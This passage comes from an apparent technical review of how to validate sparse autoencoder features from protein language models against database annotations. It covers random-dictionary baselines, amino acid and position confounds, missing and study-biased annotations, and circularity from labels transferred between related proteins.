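Adding thousands of features can improve a classifier just by giving it more inputs to fit, so Liu and colleagues also added trunk features shuffled across examples. The shuffled features changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.01.

### Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines

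An untrained dictionary is an easy baseline to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created a harder one by fixing one part of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest.

Korznikov and colleagues began with synthetic data whose true features they knew. Each data point had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of the 3,200 true features, which were random directions. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. The researchers counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction closely matched it.

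When all true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstruction still explained about 67% of the variance in the data. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

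This matters because many biological concepts are rare. If real activations resemble the synthetic ones, a dictionary may miss much of what a model represents about rare families even when it reconstructs activations well. But the synthetic features were independent, whereas biological properties tend to occur together.

The second part of the study used the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. One baseline froze the encoder at random weights, and another froze the decoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move during training but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives the results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma 2.

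| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of best single feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column shows how well the best single feature identified concepts such as a text's language or sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. The baseline scored 0.87 and the trained dictionary scored 0.90 for interpretability, judged by a language model's descriptions.

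Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests doesn't establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders. The results support their conclusion, but they don't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. The main comparison uses whichever of three baselines did best on each measure, and none did well on all of them. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, in 21 of 30 for single-feature accuracy and in 20 of 30 for editing.

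The soft-frozen baseline, which came closest, is also less random than it sounds. A direction **v** that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start **r** can be written as

$$\mathbf{v} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is any direction at right angles to **r**. Training is free to choose **u**, so every feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that matters to the model. Two random directions in Gemma 2's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68 and single-feature accuracy to 0.64, so performance didn't collapse, but even this baseline had learned something.

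### Would the same hold in biology?

There are two reasons to expect annotations to separate trained from random dictionaries better than these tests do. A language model can adapt its description to whatever a feature responds to, while a Swiss-Prot concept is fixed in advance. Most residue-level concepts are also rare, so a feature only loosely related to one will have low precision, whereas 69% accuracy on a balanced question about sentiment is much easier to reach.

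Choosing the best of 10,240 features for each concept is the same kind of selection that helped the random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with a given concept by chance.

The existing biological controls are encouraging, but they test easier cases. RumiFold's 1.1% comes from an untrained dictionary, and InterPLM's zero comes from a shuffled model with a fully trained dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained dictionary with a random one of the same width and sparsity on matching tasks, which included biomedical terms. The trained dictionary led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first. But that study used a text model, so it shows only that the advantage extends to biomedical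 vocabulary.

*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) trained a protein generator to activate 30 features enriched in proteins from a given part of the cell, then repeated the training with 30 random features to test whether the choice of features matters. For the nucleolus, a separate classifier's score rose from 0.14 to 0.99 with the enriched features, but only to 0.17 with the random ones. For P-bodies, which are small clusters of RNA and protein, the enriched features lowered the score from 0.17 to 0.05. This control shows that the features aren't interchangeable, but since all of them came from a trained dictionary, it doesn't test whether training the dictionary matters.

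A direct test would train Korznikov and colleagues' three baselines on a protein model and count how many Swiss-Prot concepts each one covers. The frozen-encoder baseline would be the most informative. F1 scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so a dictionary with a frozen decoder could learn excellent detectors and still have meaningless directions. For the same reason, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) left dictionaries with shuffled decoders out of a similar test, because their scores would have been identical to the originals'. A match with an annotation is therefore not evidence about a feature's direction, and using that direction to edit a model requires a separate test.

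Researchers can also check directions by training a dictionary several times from different random starts and comparing the results. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the similarity expected from random dictionaries.

### Amino acids, short patterns and position

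A trained dictionary on a trained model can still produce features that detect something much simpler than their label. Suppose cysteines make up 1.4% of residues and a quarter of them form annotated disulfide bonds. A feature that detects every cysteine has an F1 of 0.40 for disulfide bonds, and its AUROC is 0.995 because nearly all residues without a disulfide bond are other amino acids. Among cysteines alone, its AUROC is 0.50. Scoring a feature within a single amino acid type shows whether it detects more than the amino acid's identity.

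Liu and colleagues recorded each feature's amino acid purity, a measure of how much one residue type dominates its activity. High purity is a useful warning that a feature may only detect a residue type, but it doesn't prove it. RumiFold's feature for histidines that bind ubiquinone has an F1 of 0.96, which a plain histidine detector couldn't approach because few histidines bind ubiquinone.

The same approach works for short patterns, or *k*-mers. Cells attach certain sugars to asparagine only where it begins a particular three-residue pattern, but many copies of the pattern never receive a sugar, so the right comparison is between copies with and without one. The equivalent for DNA is comparing bound and unbound copies of a motif.

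A feature that responds only to position can score well on some concepts. Signal peptides lie at the start of a protein, so a feature that is active on the first residue of every protein finds them all. The feature's F1 is only 0.18 if 10% of the test proteins have a signal peptide, but it is 1 if all of them do.

For whole proteins, the simplest baseline is amino acid composition. When *RumiFold* shuffled the residues, structure prediction accuracy collapsed, but the score for predicting Gene Ontology terms fell only from 0.65 to 0.43. Composition may therefore explain part of what looks like knowledge of function.

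Profile models are the most demanding baseline of this kind. They record how often each amino acid occurs at each position in a family of related sequences. InterPro uses such models to assign many of its domains, so a profile will score almost perfectly against those annotations. If a feature doesn't beat the profile, its match to the annotations gives no evidence that the model has learned more than family resemblance, though the feature may still be useful.

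### A linear probe as a ceiling

A linear probe estimates the highest score a feature could reach, while the other baselines set a minimum it should exceed. The probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to find the single direction in the activations that best predicts a concept. A dictionary is trained without labels, so its best feature will usually score lower than the probe.

If the probe and the feature both score well, the dictionary has isolated the concept. If only the probe scores well, the model has the information but the dictionary has missed it or split it among several features. If neither scores well, the model may not represent the concept in a linear form. Evo 2's prophage feature has a correlation of 0.636, close to the 0.680 achieved by a trained classifier.

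Probes can also show whether a low count of matches is due to the dictionary. In *RumiFold*, a probe on the raw ESMC input predicted active sites with a PR-AUC of 0.71 in one test, although the ESMC dictionary had a dedicated feature for only 7 of 69 active-site concepts. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the input contained much information about active sites that the dictionary didn't isolate. The probe's score fell to 0.15 on unfamiliar protein families, so a probe's score is a valid ceiling only for the kind of proteins used to measure it.

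A probe can rely on amino acid identity or position just as a feature can, so it also needs controls. It should use the same split of proteins as the feature and the same comparisons within one amino acid type.

### Matching controls to claims

| Control | Question it answers | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled annotations, keeping the best score per concept | Could the best of thousands of features score this well by chance? | The real best score is within the range of the shuffled ones |
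| Held-out proteins | Did choosing the best feature inflate its score? | The score drops sharply on new proteins |
| Shuffled or untrained model weights | Does the match depend on what the model learned? | The shuffled model's features match the same concepts |
| Dictionary trained on the model's input | Did the model add anything to what it received? | The input's features cover the same concepts equally well |
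| Neurons and principal components | Is the dictionary better than simpler ways to divide up the activations? | They cover as many concepts with similar scores |
| Untrained or partly frozen dictionary of the same size | Did training the dictionary matter? | Its best matches score about as well |
| Amino acid identity, *k*-mers, position and composition | Does the feature detect something simpler than its label? | The score falls to chance among residues that share the simple property |
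| Profile model | Does the feature show more than family resemblance? | The profile finds the same residues or proteins |
| Linear probe | How much of the available information does the feature capture? | The probe scores well but the best feature doesn't |

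## Allowing for missing and uneven annotations

Missing annotations usually make scores too low, as in the test of Evo 2's prophage feature, while most controls guard against scores that are too high. But the effect differs between features, and a feature for a well-studied family can score higher than it should.

### What missing annotations do to a score

Biological databases are open-world, meaning a missing record doesn't show that a property is absent. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, give protein function as an example. Nobody has tested any protein for every function, and an experiment can miss a function because a partner molecule was missing or the temperature was wrong.

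Suppose 1,000 residues have a property, and a feature is active on 1,000 residues, 900 of them correctly. Its true precision and recall are both 0.9. Now suppose curators have annotated a random 60% of the true cases. The feature is active on 90% of these 600 residues, or 540. Its observed recall is still 540/600 = 0.9, but its observed precision falls to 540/1,000 = 0.54. If *c* is the fraction of true cases with an annotation, and *P* and *R* are the true precision and recall, then

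$$P_{\text{obs}} = cP, \qquad R_{\text{obs}} = R, \qquad F_{1,\text{obs}} = \frac{2cPR}{cP + R}$$

The observed F1 is about 0.68 instead of 0.9. If curators have annotated a fraction *c* of a concept's true cases, a perfect feature would score 2*c*/(1 + *c*), which is below the usual threshold for a match when *c* is less than a third.

The fraction *c* is usually unknown, but it can be very small. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction* includes an experimental screen of about 3,600 genes for one function. The screen identified 424 genes, but only 21 of them had the annotation. A feature that found exactly those 424 genes would have an observed precision of 0.05. Screens also produce errors, and 12 annotated genes tested negative in this one.

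AUROC is much less sensitive to random gaps. If a share α of the unannotated residues have the property, an AUROC of *A* falls to

$$A_{\text{obs}} = A - \alpha\,(A - 0.5)$$

If a concept covers 1% of residues and 60% of those are annotated, α is only 0.4%, so an AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.948. For a rare concept, a feature's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is multiplied by about √*c*, which lowers it from 0.90 to 0.70 in the first example.

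Missing annotations can also change which threshold looks best. They reduce precision by the same factor at every threshold, so F1 peaks at a stricter threshold than it would with complete labels. In an example from Ramola and colleagues, 30% of cases were positive but only 10% were labelled positive, a quarter of those wrongly. The best F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.30, and its threshold rose from 0.19 to 0.50. The best MCC fell from 0.66 to 0.22, but its threshold stayed at 0.29. InterPLM maximises F1, so its thresholds may be too strict for poorly annotated concepts.

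### When the gaps follow research interest

The formula for observed precision assumes that curators annotate true cases at random. In practice they annotate what researchers have studied. Suppose a concept covers 500 residues in a well-studied protein family, of which 90% are annotated, and 500 in a neglected family, of which 30% are annotated. Overall, *c* is still 0.6. One feature detects 90% of the residues in the well-studied family and 10% in the neglected one. A second feature detects 10% and 90%, respectively. Neither has any false positives.

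| Feature mainly detects | True precision | True recall | True F1 | Observed precision | Observed recall | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied family | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neglected family | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The two features are equally good, but only the first counts as a match. Its observed F1 is also higher than its true F1, because its observed recall leaves out most of the residues the feature misses. *RumiFold* describes its label scores as lower bounds, which is safe for precision but not for recall or F1.

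Wang, Wen and Morrison (2024), in *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation*, showed that such gaps can reverse a comparison. They simulated genes that cause a disease by changing either a protein's sequence or how much of it a cell makes. One classifier used sequence evidence, which was the better predictor, and the other used expression evidence. When causal genes with strong expression evidence were more likely to have a label, the weaker classifier got the higher AUROC, even though every label was correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't compute F1 or draw ROC curves from incomplete gene sets.

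Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, are more optimistic. They scored real predictions of protein function, then rescored them after more experimental annotations had accumulated. They found that missing annotations can matter a good deal, but large evaluations were still "almost surprisingly reliable". *Automatic Gene Function Prediction in the 2020's* similarly reports that gaps in the test labels have little effect on how methods rank.

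These results are about methods that predict many functions for many proteins, so errors in different directions can partly cancel out. They offer some reassurance when comparing two whole dictionaries. But a score for one feature and one concept has no such averaging, so it depends on how well curators have covered that concept.

### How uneven the records are

Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, counted human annotations as of 2015. When they left out automatic annotations and those for cellular location, 16% of protein-coding genes had 58% of the annotations, and about a third had none. When they included automatic annotations, 27% of genes had 69%. The well-studied genes also had more specific terms. A feature for a neglected process may therefore match only a generic term, even if the feature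 is specific.

Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* that inequality in what the Gene Ontology records about human proteins stayed high from 2013 to 2022. They measured it with the same statistic that economists use for income inequality. They cite earlier research which found that scientists still favour genes that were easy to study in the 1980s and 1990s, and that funders and peer reviewers tend to see unfamiliar proteins as risky. They also found only a weak correlation between how often papers mention a protein and how much the database records about it. Some missing annotations may therefore already be in the literature, but curators have not yet added them to the database.

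Restricting a test to experimental evidence doesn't remove the bias. Schnoes, Ream and colleagues (2013), in *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function*, traced experimental annotations to 76,137 articles. Of these, 108 (0.14%) covered at least 100 proteins each, and together they accounted for 25% of the annotated proteins. Experiments this large can usually detect only one kind of property. In these articles, 57% of the terms described where a protein is in the cell, compared with 17–25% in smaller studies, and 5% described its molecular function, compared with 22–26%. If a feature matches a cellular location, it is worth checking whether most of the labels come from a single microscopy study. The Gene Ontology now has separate evidence codes for high-throughput experiments, so researchers can repeat the test without those annotations.

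Coverage has improved since then. Aleksander and colleagues report that 84% of human protein-coding genes now have at least one reviewed annotation inferred from an evolutionary tree, but only 47% have one for each of molecular function, cellular location and biological process. The average share of genes with at least one such annotation is 78% in vertebrates, 54% in fungi, 49% in bacteria, 43% in plants and 35% in archaea. Direct evidence is much rarer. Zhapa-Camacho, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors*, found that about one in seven Swiss-Prot proteins (79,973) had experimental or similarly curated functional annotations in 2023.

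Labels for single-cell features also depend on the database release. Tomczak and colleagues tested gene lists from 104 disease analyses against yearly versions of the Gene Ontology from 2004 to 2015. They measured agreement between two versions as the number of terms significant with both, divided by the number significant with either. When they kept the 2015 ontology but used annotations from 2010 or earlier, the median agreement with the 2015 results was at most 0.1.

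A correct label can be unavailable, as it was for the influenza list. Researchers had known since 1981 that infected cells respond to interferon-gamma, but the Gene Ontology had no term for this response until 2008. By 2011 the term covered only 15 genes, 2 of which were among the 967 in the influenza list. In 2012 it covered 87 genes and became significant. In 2011, a feature for this response would not have received its proper label, even with a suitable background list.

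Labels can disappear too. Aleksander and colleagues report that the Gene Ontology removed 4,173 terms, roughly a tenth of the total, and added 768 in about three years. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* notes that protein records can also drop out of the current UniProt release, although a separate archive keeps their sequences. Anyone who publishes a validation should therefore store the labels along with the scores.

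### False positives that turned out to be missing labels

Simon and Zou used InterPLM to look for missing annotations in Swiss-Prot. One feature, f/939, is active on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had the motif annotation. In the remaining protein, the sequence around the active residue closely resembled the annotated motifs, and the protein's InterPro entry listed a Nudix motif.

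Another feature, f/436, is active over about 80 residues in peptidase S1 domains, which occur in enzymes that cut other proteins. Simon and Zou found a protein that activated the feature but lacked the domain annotation in Swiss-Prot, although other databases recorded the domain. They used a third feature, f/9046, to suggest where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but they had no outside confirmation and called for further work.

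The first two cases are convincing examples of gaps in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro is not fully independent evidence, because both it and the feature may rely on family resemblance. InterPro also confirmed only that each protein contains the motif or domain, not that the feature was active at that location.

Simon and Zou also write that false positives "often" indicate missing annotations. They chose these examples and don't report how many false positives they checked or how many turned out to be real errors, so the examples can't support the word "often".

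Explaining away other false positives in the same way is risky. An observed precision of 0.54 could mean a true precision of 0.9 with 60% of cases annotated, or a true precision of 0.54 with complete annotations. If a researcher treats every false positive as a discovery, no result could show that the label is wrong.

### Checking a random sample

Researchers can estimate the share of false positives that are really missing labels by checking a random sample. They should fix the feature's label and threshold first, then sample from all the unannotated residues or proteins where the feature is active. The strongest activations are tempting, but they are probably the most likely to be correct. If *u* is the share of the sample that has the property, then

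$$P = P_{\text{obs}} + (1 - P_{\text{obs}})\,u$$

Suppose the feature with an observed precision of 0.54 has 460 unannotated activations, and reviewers confirm 40 of a random sample of 100. The estimated precision is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.40 = 0.72, with a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.77. The estimate is well above the observed 0.54 but well below 0.9.

The share of candidates confirmed varies too widely between studies for one standard correction to suit them all. *Computationally Driven, Quantitative Experiments Discover Genes Required for Mitochondrial Biogenesis* tested computer predictions about yeast genes in the laboratory and found that 56% were correct. It confirmed 109 proteins, including 68 from genes with no previously known function. Only about 7% of the possible prophages that Lindsey and colleagues reviewed were likely to be viral.

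The reviewers should not know which cases activated the feature, so the sample should also include similar residues or proteins where the feature is inactive, and some that already have the annotation. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) shows why it helps to include annotated cases. In that study, people checked both a program's predictions and the reference labels in a task that links names in a text to database entries. The predictions passed about as often as the labels or more often.

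It also helps to decide in advance what counts as confirmation and to allow "cannot tell" as an answer. For a binding site, a solved structure with the bound molecule would be good evidence, while an annotation from another database that uses sequence similarity would be weaker.

A comparison between dictionaries needs a sample from each. *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population*, by Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues, describes a bias in evaluating systems that extract facts from documents. Judges had checked only the combined predictions of existing systems, so a correct fact that only a new system found counted as an error. The same would happen if reviewers checked one dictionary's false positives and then used the enlarged set of labels to score another. *The impact of incomplete knowledge on evaluation* (2009), which also used yeast mitochondria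 as a test case, reports that evaluations with incomplete labels underestimate some prediction methods more than others.

### Scoring against annotations added later

Another approach is to wait for curators to add annotations. The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) has done this since 2010 for programs that predict protein function. Research groups submit predictions by a deadline, and the organisers later score them on proteins that have gained experimental annotations since. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth round, CAFA4, which compared 148 methods on 46,205 proteins over five years.

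CAFA4 added a separate test for proteins that already had some experimental annotations and then gained more of the same type. The methods did worse on these proteins, and their rankings were less stable over time. Kahanda, Funk and colleagues (2015), in *A close look at protein function prediction evaluation protocols*, had found a similar problem. In an ordinary test on held-out human proteins, one method scored 0.55 for molecular function and a simpler one scored 0.41. On functions that curators later added to already annotated proteins, both scored 0.20. Kahanda and colleagues suggest that curators record easy functions first and more specific ones later.

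Later annotations are still incomplete. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAFA*, point out that CAFA's first scoring period usually lasts only four to six months, so a correct prediction still counts as wrong if nobody has confirmed it by then. Their server, LAFA, keeps prediction programs fixed and rescores them with each data release, about every eight weeks. An initial test used 7,401 proteins that gained experimental annotations between September 2025 and March 2026. It also included simple baselines, such as copying annotations from similar proteins or predicting the most common terms for every protein.

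The same design would work for features, without having to wait for new annotations. A researcher could choose each feature's label and threshold using an old database release, list the unannotated proteins where the feature is active, and look them up in the current release. A sparse autoencoder trains without annotations, so newer labels can't leak into its features unless someone used them to select the dictionary.

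The useful comparison is between unannotated proteins where the feature is active and similar ones where it isn't. If the first group gains the annotation much more often in a later release, the feature was probably detecting missing annotations. But few proteins will gain any particular annotation in a short time. Zhapa-Camacho and colleagues counted 4,236 new functional annotations on 2,236 Swiss-Prot proteins in just under seven months, spread over an ontology with tens of thousands of terms. For most concepts, the releases will have to be several years apart.

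New annotations also depend on how much a protein is studied. Proteins that nobody studies will rarely gain one, even if the feature's prediction is correct, so the two groups should have similar numbers of earlier annotations.

### Correcting the score

If annotations are missing at random, dividing the observed precision by *c* gives the true precision, but *c* is hard to estimate. *Computational analysis of mRNA expression profiling in the inner ear* describes a common method, which trains a classifier to predict which examples have a label. A clear-cut true case has a label with probability *c*, so the classifier's average output on labelled examples estimates *c*. Dividing each output by this estimate should give the probability that the example truly has the property. In that study, 1,128 of the resulting values were greater than 1, which shows how rough the estimate can be.

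Jiang and colleagues derived a formula for how much F1 would rise if the missing annotations were added:

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1\,\rho\,\frac{2R - F_1}{2R + F_1\,\rho}$$

Here *F*₁ and *R* are the observed values, and ρ is the number of missing annotations divided by the number of existing ones. In the first example, ρ is 400/600, or about 0.67. With an F1 of 0.675 and a recall of 0.9, the formula gives an increase of 0.225, which brings F1 to its true value of 0.9.

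The formula assumes that the feature has the same recall on missing cases as on annotated ones. If its recall on the missing cases were 0.45 instead of 0.9, it would find only 180 of those 400 residues, and its true F1 would be 0.72, only slightly above the observed 0.68. Jiang and colleagues consider lower performance on new annotations more realistic, and in their simulations it made the effect of missing annotations much smaller.

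Ramola and colleagues' correction also allows for wrong labels. They tested it on 14 datasets in which they knew the right answers and had hidden some of them. It recovered the real scores almost perfectly when given the true rates of missing and wrong labels, but the corrected scores were slightly too high when those rates were estimated. However, they hid the labels at random. Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, warn that most methods of this kind assume labels are missing at random, and that this assumption gives poor estimates when, for example, doctors diagnose severe cases more often than mild ones. Similarly, proteins in well-studied families are more likely to be annotated.

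It therefore makes sense to report the uncorrected score first, then corrected scores for a range of plausible values of *c*. Since true precision can't exceed 1, an observed precision of 0.54 means *c* is at least 0.54 if annotations are missing at random. The true F1 in the example would then be between 0.68, if no annotations are missing, and 0.95, if *c* is 0.54. A range this wide may justify checking a sample by hand.

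### Splitting results by annotation depth and organism

Comparing well-annotated with poorly annotated proteins can show whether missing labels explain a feature's false positives. If they do, precision should rise as annotation becomes more complete. A feature with a true precision of 0.9 would have an observed precision of 0.36 on proteins where curators have recorded 40% of true cases, and 0.72 where they have recorded 80%. If precision is about the same in both groups, the false positives are probably real errors.

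The number of experimental annotations on a protein is a reasonable measure of annotation depth, as long as the count excludes the concept being tested. Otherwise, having the label for that concept would itself move a protein into the well-annotated group. The groups should also contain similar protein families, because precision depends on how common the concept is in each group.

Scoring each organism separately shows whether a result depends on a few heavily studied species. In 2022, human genes had 147,872 of the Gene Ontology's 713,330 experimental annotations, according to *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, so a pooled score gives them a lot of weight. The type of evidence also differs between species. Schnoes and colleagues found that 62% of the annotated proteins in fission yeast had only high-throughput evidence, compared with 35% in humans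 and 5% in *E. coli*.

Researchers also use different organisms to study different questions. Many use the worm *C. elegans* to study development, for example, so a feature for a developmental process may match the annotations in worms but appear to fail in other animals. *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity* argues that these choices of organism can make genes within one species look more alike in function than they are.

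Škunca and Dessimoz (2015), in *Phylogenetic Profiling*, show a simple way to test whether a conclusion holds when labels are missing. They were studying how many genomes a function-prediction method needs, and they repeated the analysis using only proteins with at least five annotations, then again after deleting 60% of all annotations at random. The deletion lowered the scores, but in both versions the benefit of adding genomes levelled off at around 100, as in the original analysis. A researcher comparing two dictionaries could repeat the comparison with the same changes to the annotations and check whether the same dictionary still scores higher. To imitate study bias, the researcher should also delete annotations mainly from the less-studied families.

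## Separating learned function from shared ancestry

Existing annotations can mislead as much as missing ones, because most are inferred by software or a curator from a protein's relatives rather than from measurements of the protein itself. A language model trained on those relatives can learn the similarities behind the inference, so a feature can match an annotation even when both indicate the wrong function.

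### How a label and a feature come to agree

The digestive enzyme trypsin, which cuts other proteins, shows how this happens:

1. Biochemists measure the cutting activity in trypsin and some similar enzymes.
2. Curators align the sequences of their relatives and build a profile model of the family.
3. A database scans millions of other sequences with the profile. Every sequence that scores above a cutoff gets the family's domain label, and often the Gene Ontology term for the activity as well.
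4. A protein language model trains on a large collection of natural sequences that includes many of these relatives. Recognising the family helps it predict their hidden residues.
5. A sparse autoencoder isolates a feature that is active on the family.
6. A researcher scores the feature against the database and finds a close match.

The language model never sees the labels. The match arises because the label and the feature both depend on the resemblance between relatives. (Structures predicted from related sequences can be circular in a similar way.) If *s*(*x*) is the profile score of sequence *x* and *t* is the cutoff, the transferred label is

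$$y(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule does not use the protein's own activity, so the label would stay the same if a mutation destroyed that activity but barely changed the profile score.

Suppose the rule labels a family of 1,000 proteins, of which 850 cut other proteins. Against these labels, a feature that detects the whole family has an F1 of 1. A feature that detects exactly the 850 active proteins has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92. The two F1 scores would swap if they were measured against actual activity. Scoring against the database labels therefore favors the family detector, even though the other feature is better at detecting function.

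*Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* (Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues, 2012) found signs that copying annotations between related genes distorts the records. At the time, less than 1% of Gene Ontology annotations had experimental support. Using only those annotations, the study compared 395,328 pairs of related genes from 13 genomes and found almost no correlation between sequence similarity and functional similarity (−0.02). The correlation was 0.45 for Enzyme Commission numbers, which classify enzymes by the reaction they speed up and carry no evidence codes. Copying could explain much of the difference because it happens mostly between close relatives. But incomplete experimental records would also weaken the Gene Ontology correlation, and an enzyme's reaction may follow its sequence more closely than other functions do.

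A feature's close match to transferred labels shows that the model represents the family, but not that it represents the activity, because a feature that detects only the family would score at least as well.

### Evidence that models store families

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, looked for family-specific features in the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. For each feature, they took the InterPro family of the protein that activated it most strongly, chose the activation threshold with the best F1 for that family and tested it on held-out proteins. They called a feature family-specific if its F1 was above 0.7. They first clustered Swiss-Prot at 30% sequence identity, so near-identical proteins can't explain the scores.

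Family-specific features were most common in early-to-middle layers. One is active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and similar antibiotics, but only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. The number of family-specific features rose when Adams and colleagues allowed fewer active features per residue or trained a larger dictionary. Because they tested each feature against a single family, the count can leave out features that respond to several related families.

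A classifier trained on the features predicts where a protein ends up, inside or outside the cell. For proteins outside the cell, one of the most useful features marks the site where the cell cuts off a signal peptide, the tag that sends a protein out. Another is active only on cuticle proteins, which support insect exoskeletons. Both features predict the location, but the first detects part of the export mechanism, which many unrelated proteins share, while the second detects a kind of protein that is found outside the cell.

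*Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (Gordon, Lu and Abbeel, 2025) traced a model's predictions back to its training data using influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training sequence counted for more or less. It studied the probability that ESM-2 assigns to four proteins, including green fluorescent protein. An ordinary similarity search found some of the most influential training sequences, and influence fell as sequences became less similar to the protein. Influence functions are approximate and the study covered only four proteins, but the result is consistent with the observation in *Impact of phylogeny on the inference of functional sectors* (2024) that language models predict the effects of mutations better for proteins with more relatives.

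The model may store units smaller than a protein family. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) considered three explanations for how ESM-2 predicts which residues touch. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding, stored a separate model of each family, or stored pairs of short motifs that different families can share.

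One test of the first explanation used 18 protein variants that lack part of a folded domain. ESMFold, which relies on ESM-2, generally predicted the same shape for these variants as for the matching part of the full protein. The predicted shapes left water-avoiding residues exposed where the missing part would have covered them. A model that had learned the physics should not predict this.

They then hid a whole protein except for two short segments that touch, and gradually revealed more residues. Residues next to the segments were about three times as effective as random ones at restoring the predicted contact. If ESM-2 had to identify the protein's family first, residues anywhere in the protein should help about equally. In one protein, ESM-2 predicted the contact with 14 neighbouring residues revealed on each side, but not with 13. This supports the idea that ESM-2 stores pairs of motifs.

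"The model represents the family" should therefore be read to mean only that some of the model's activations respond to sequence patterns that the members share. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* similarly argues that these models capture local patterns of residues, which is different from inferring how sequences are related.

### Dictionaries trained on annotations

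The labels can also enter the training of the dictionary, which creates a second circle. *ProtSAE* reserves some features for chosen concepts, such as Gene Ontology terms, and adds two terms to the usual reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

The second loss term penalises wrong predictions of the annotations. The third penalises violations of the ontology's logic, such as a specific category that doesn't fall within its broader one. The reserved features take their encoder directions from a classifier trained with these two loss terms. The reconstruction error can rescale these directions but not rotate them.

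Each reserved feature is therefore a linear probe built into a dictionary. Matching its training labels shows only that the training worked. (Simon and Zou chose dictionaries by their agreement with Swiss-Prot, which is a much milder version of the same problem.) A fair test needs experimentally labeled proteins that are neither in the training set nor closely related to any protein in it.

The main benchmark in *ProtSAE* meets much of this standard. It has 77,647 Swiss-Prot proteins, selected by evidence codes that are mostly experimental, and it records groups of similar proteins, so a split can keep relatives together. ProtSAE's best F1 over all thresholds, with precision and recall averaged over proteins, was 0.58, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary TopK dictionary. A linear probe is a fairer comparison because, like ProtSAE, it learns from labels. It scored 0.54 on F1 and did better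 than ProtSAE on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.52 against 0.49).

A second test compared single features with 15 Gene Ontology terms, using 5,000 proteins with each term and 5,000 without it. The test set excluded the training proteins, but the study does not mention removing their relatives. The proteins came from UniProtKB, where software generated most of the annotations, so many of the test labels may also be copies. A profile built from the training proteins might also do well on this test.

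In one of the study's examples, the feature trained for "iron ion binding" is strongly active on the part of a bacterial protein that forms a TonB-dependent receptor. Many of these receptors import iron, but some import vitamin B12 instead. Running the feature on the vitamin B12 receptors would help show whether it detects iron binding or the receptor family.

### Experimental labels and homology-aware splits

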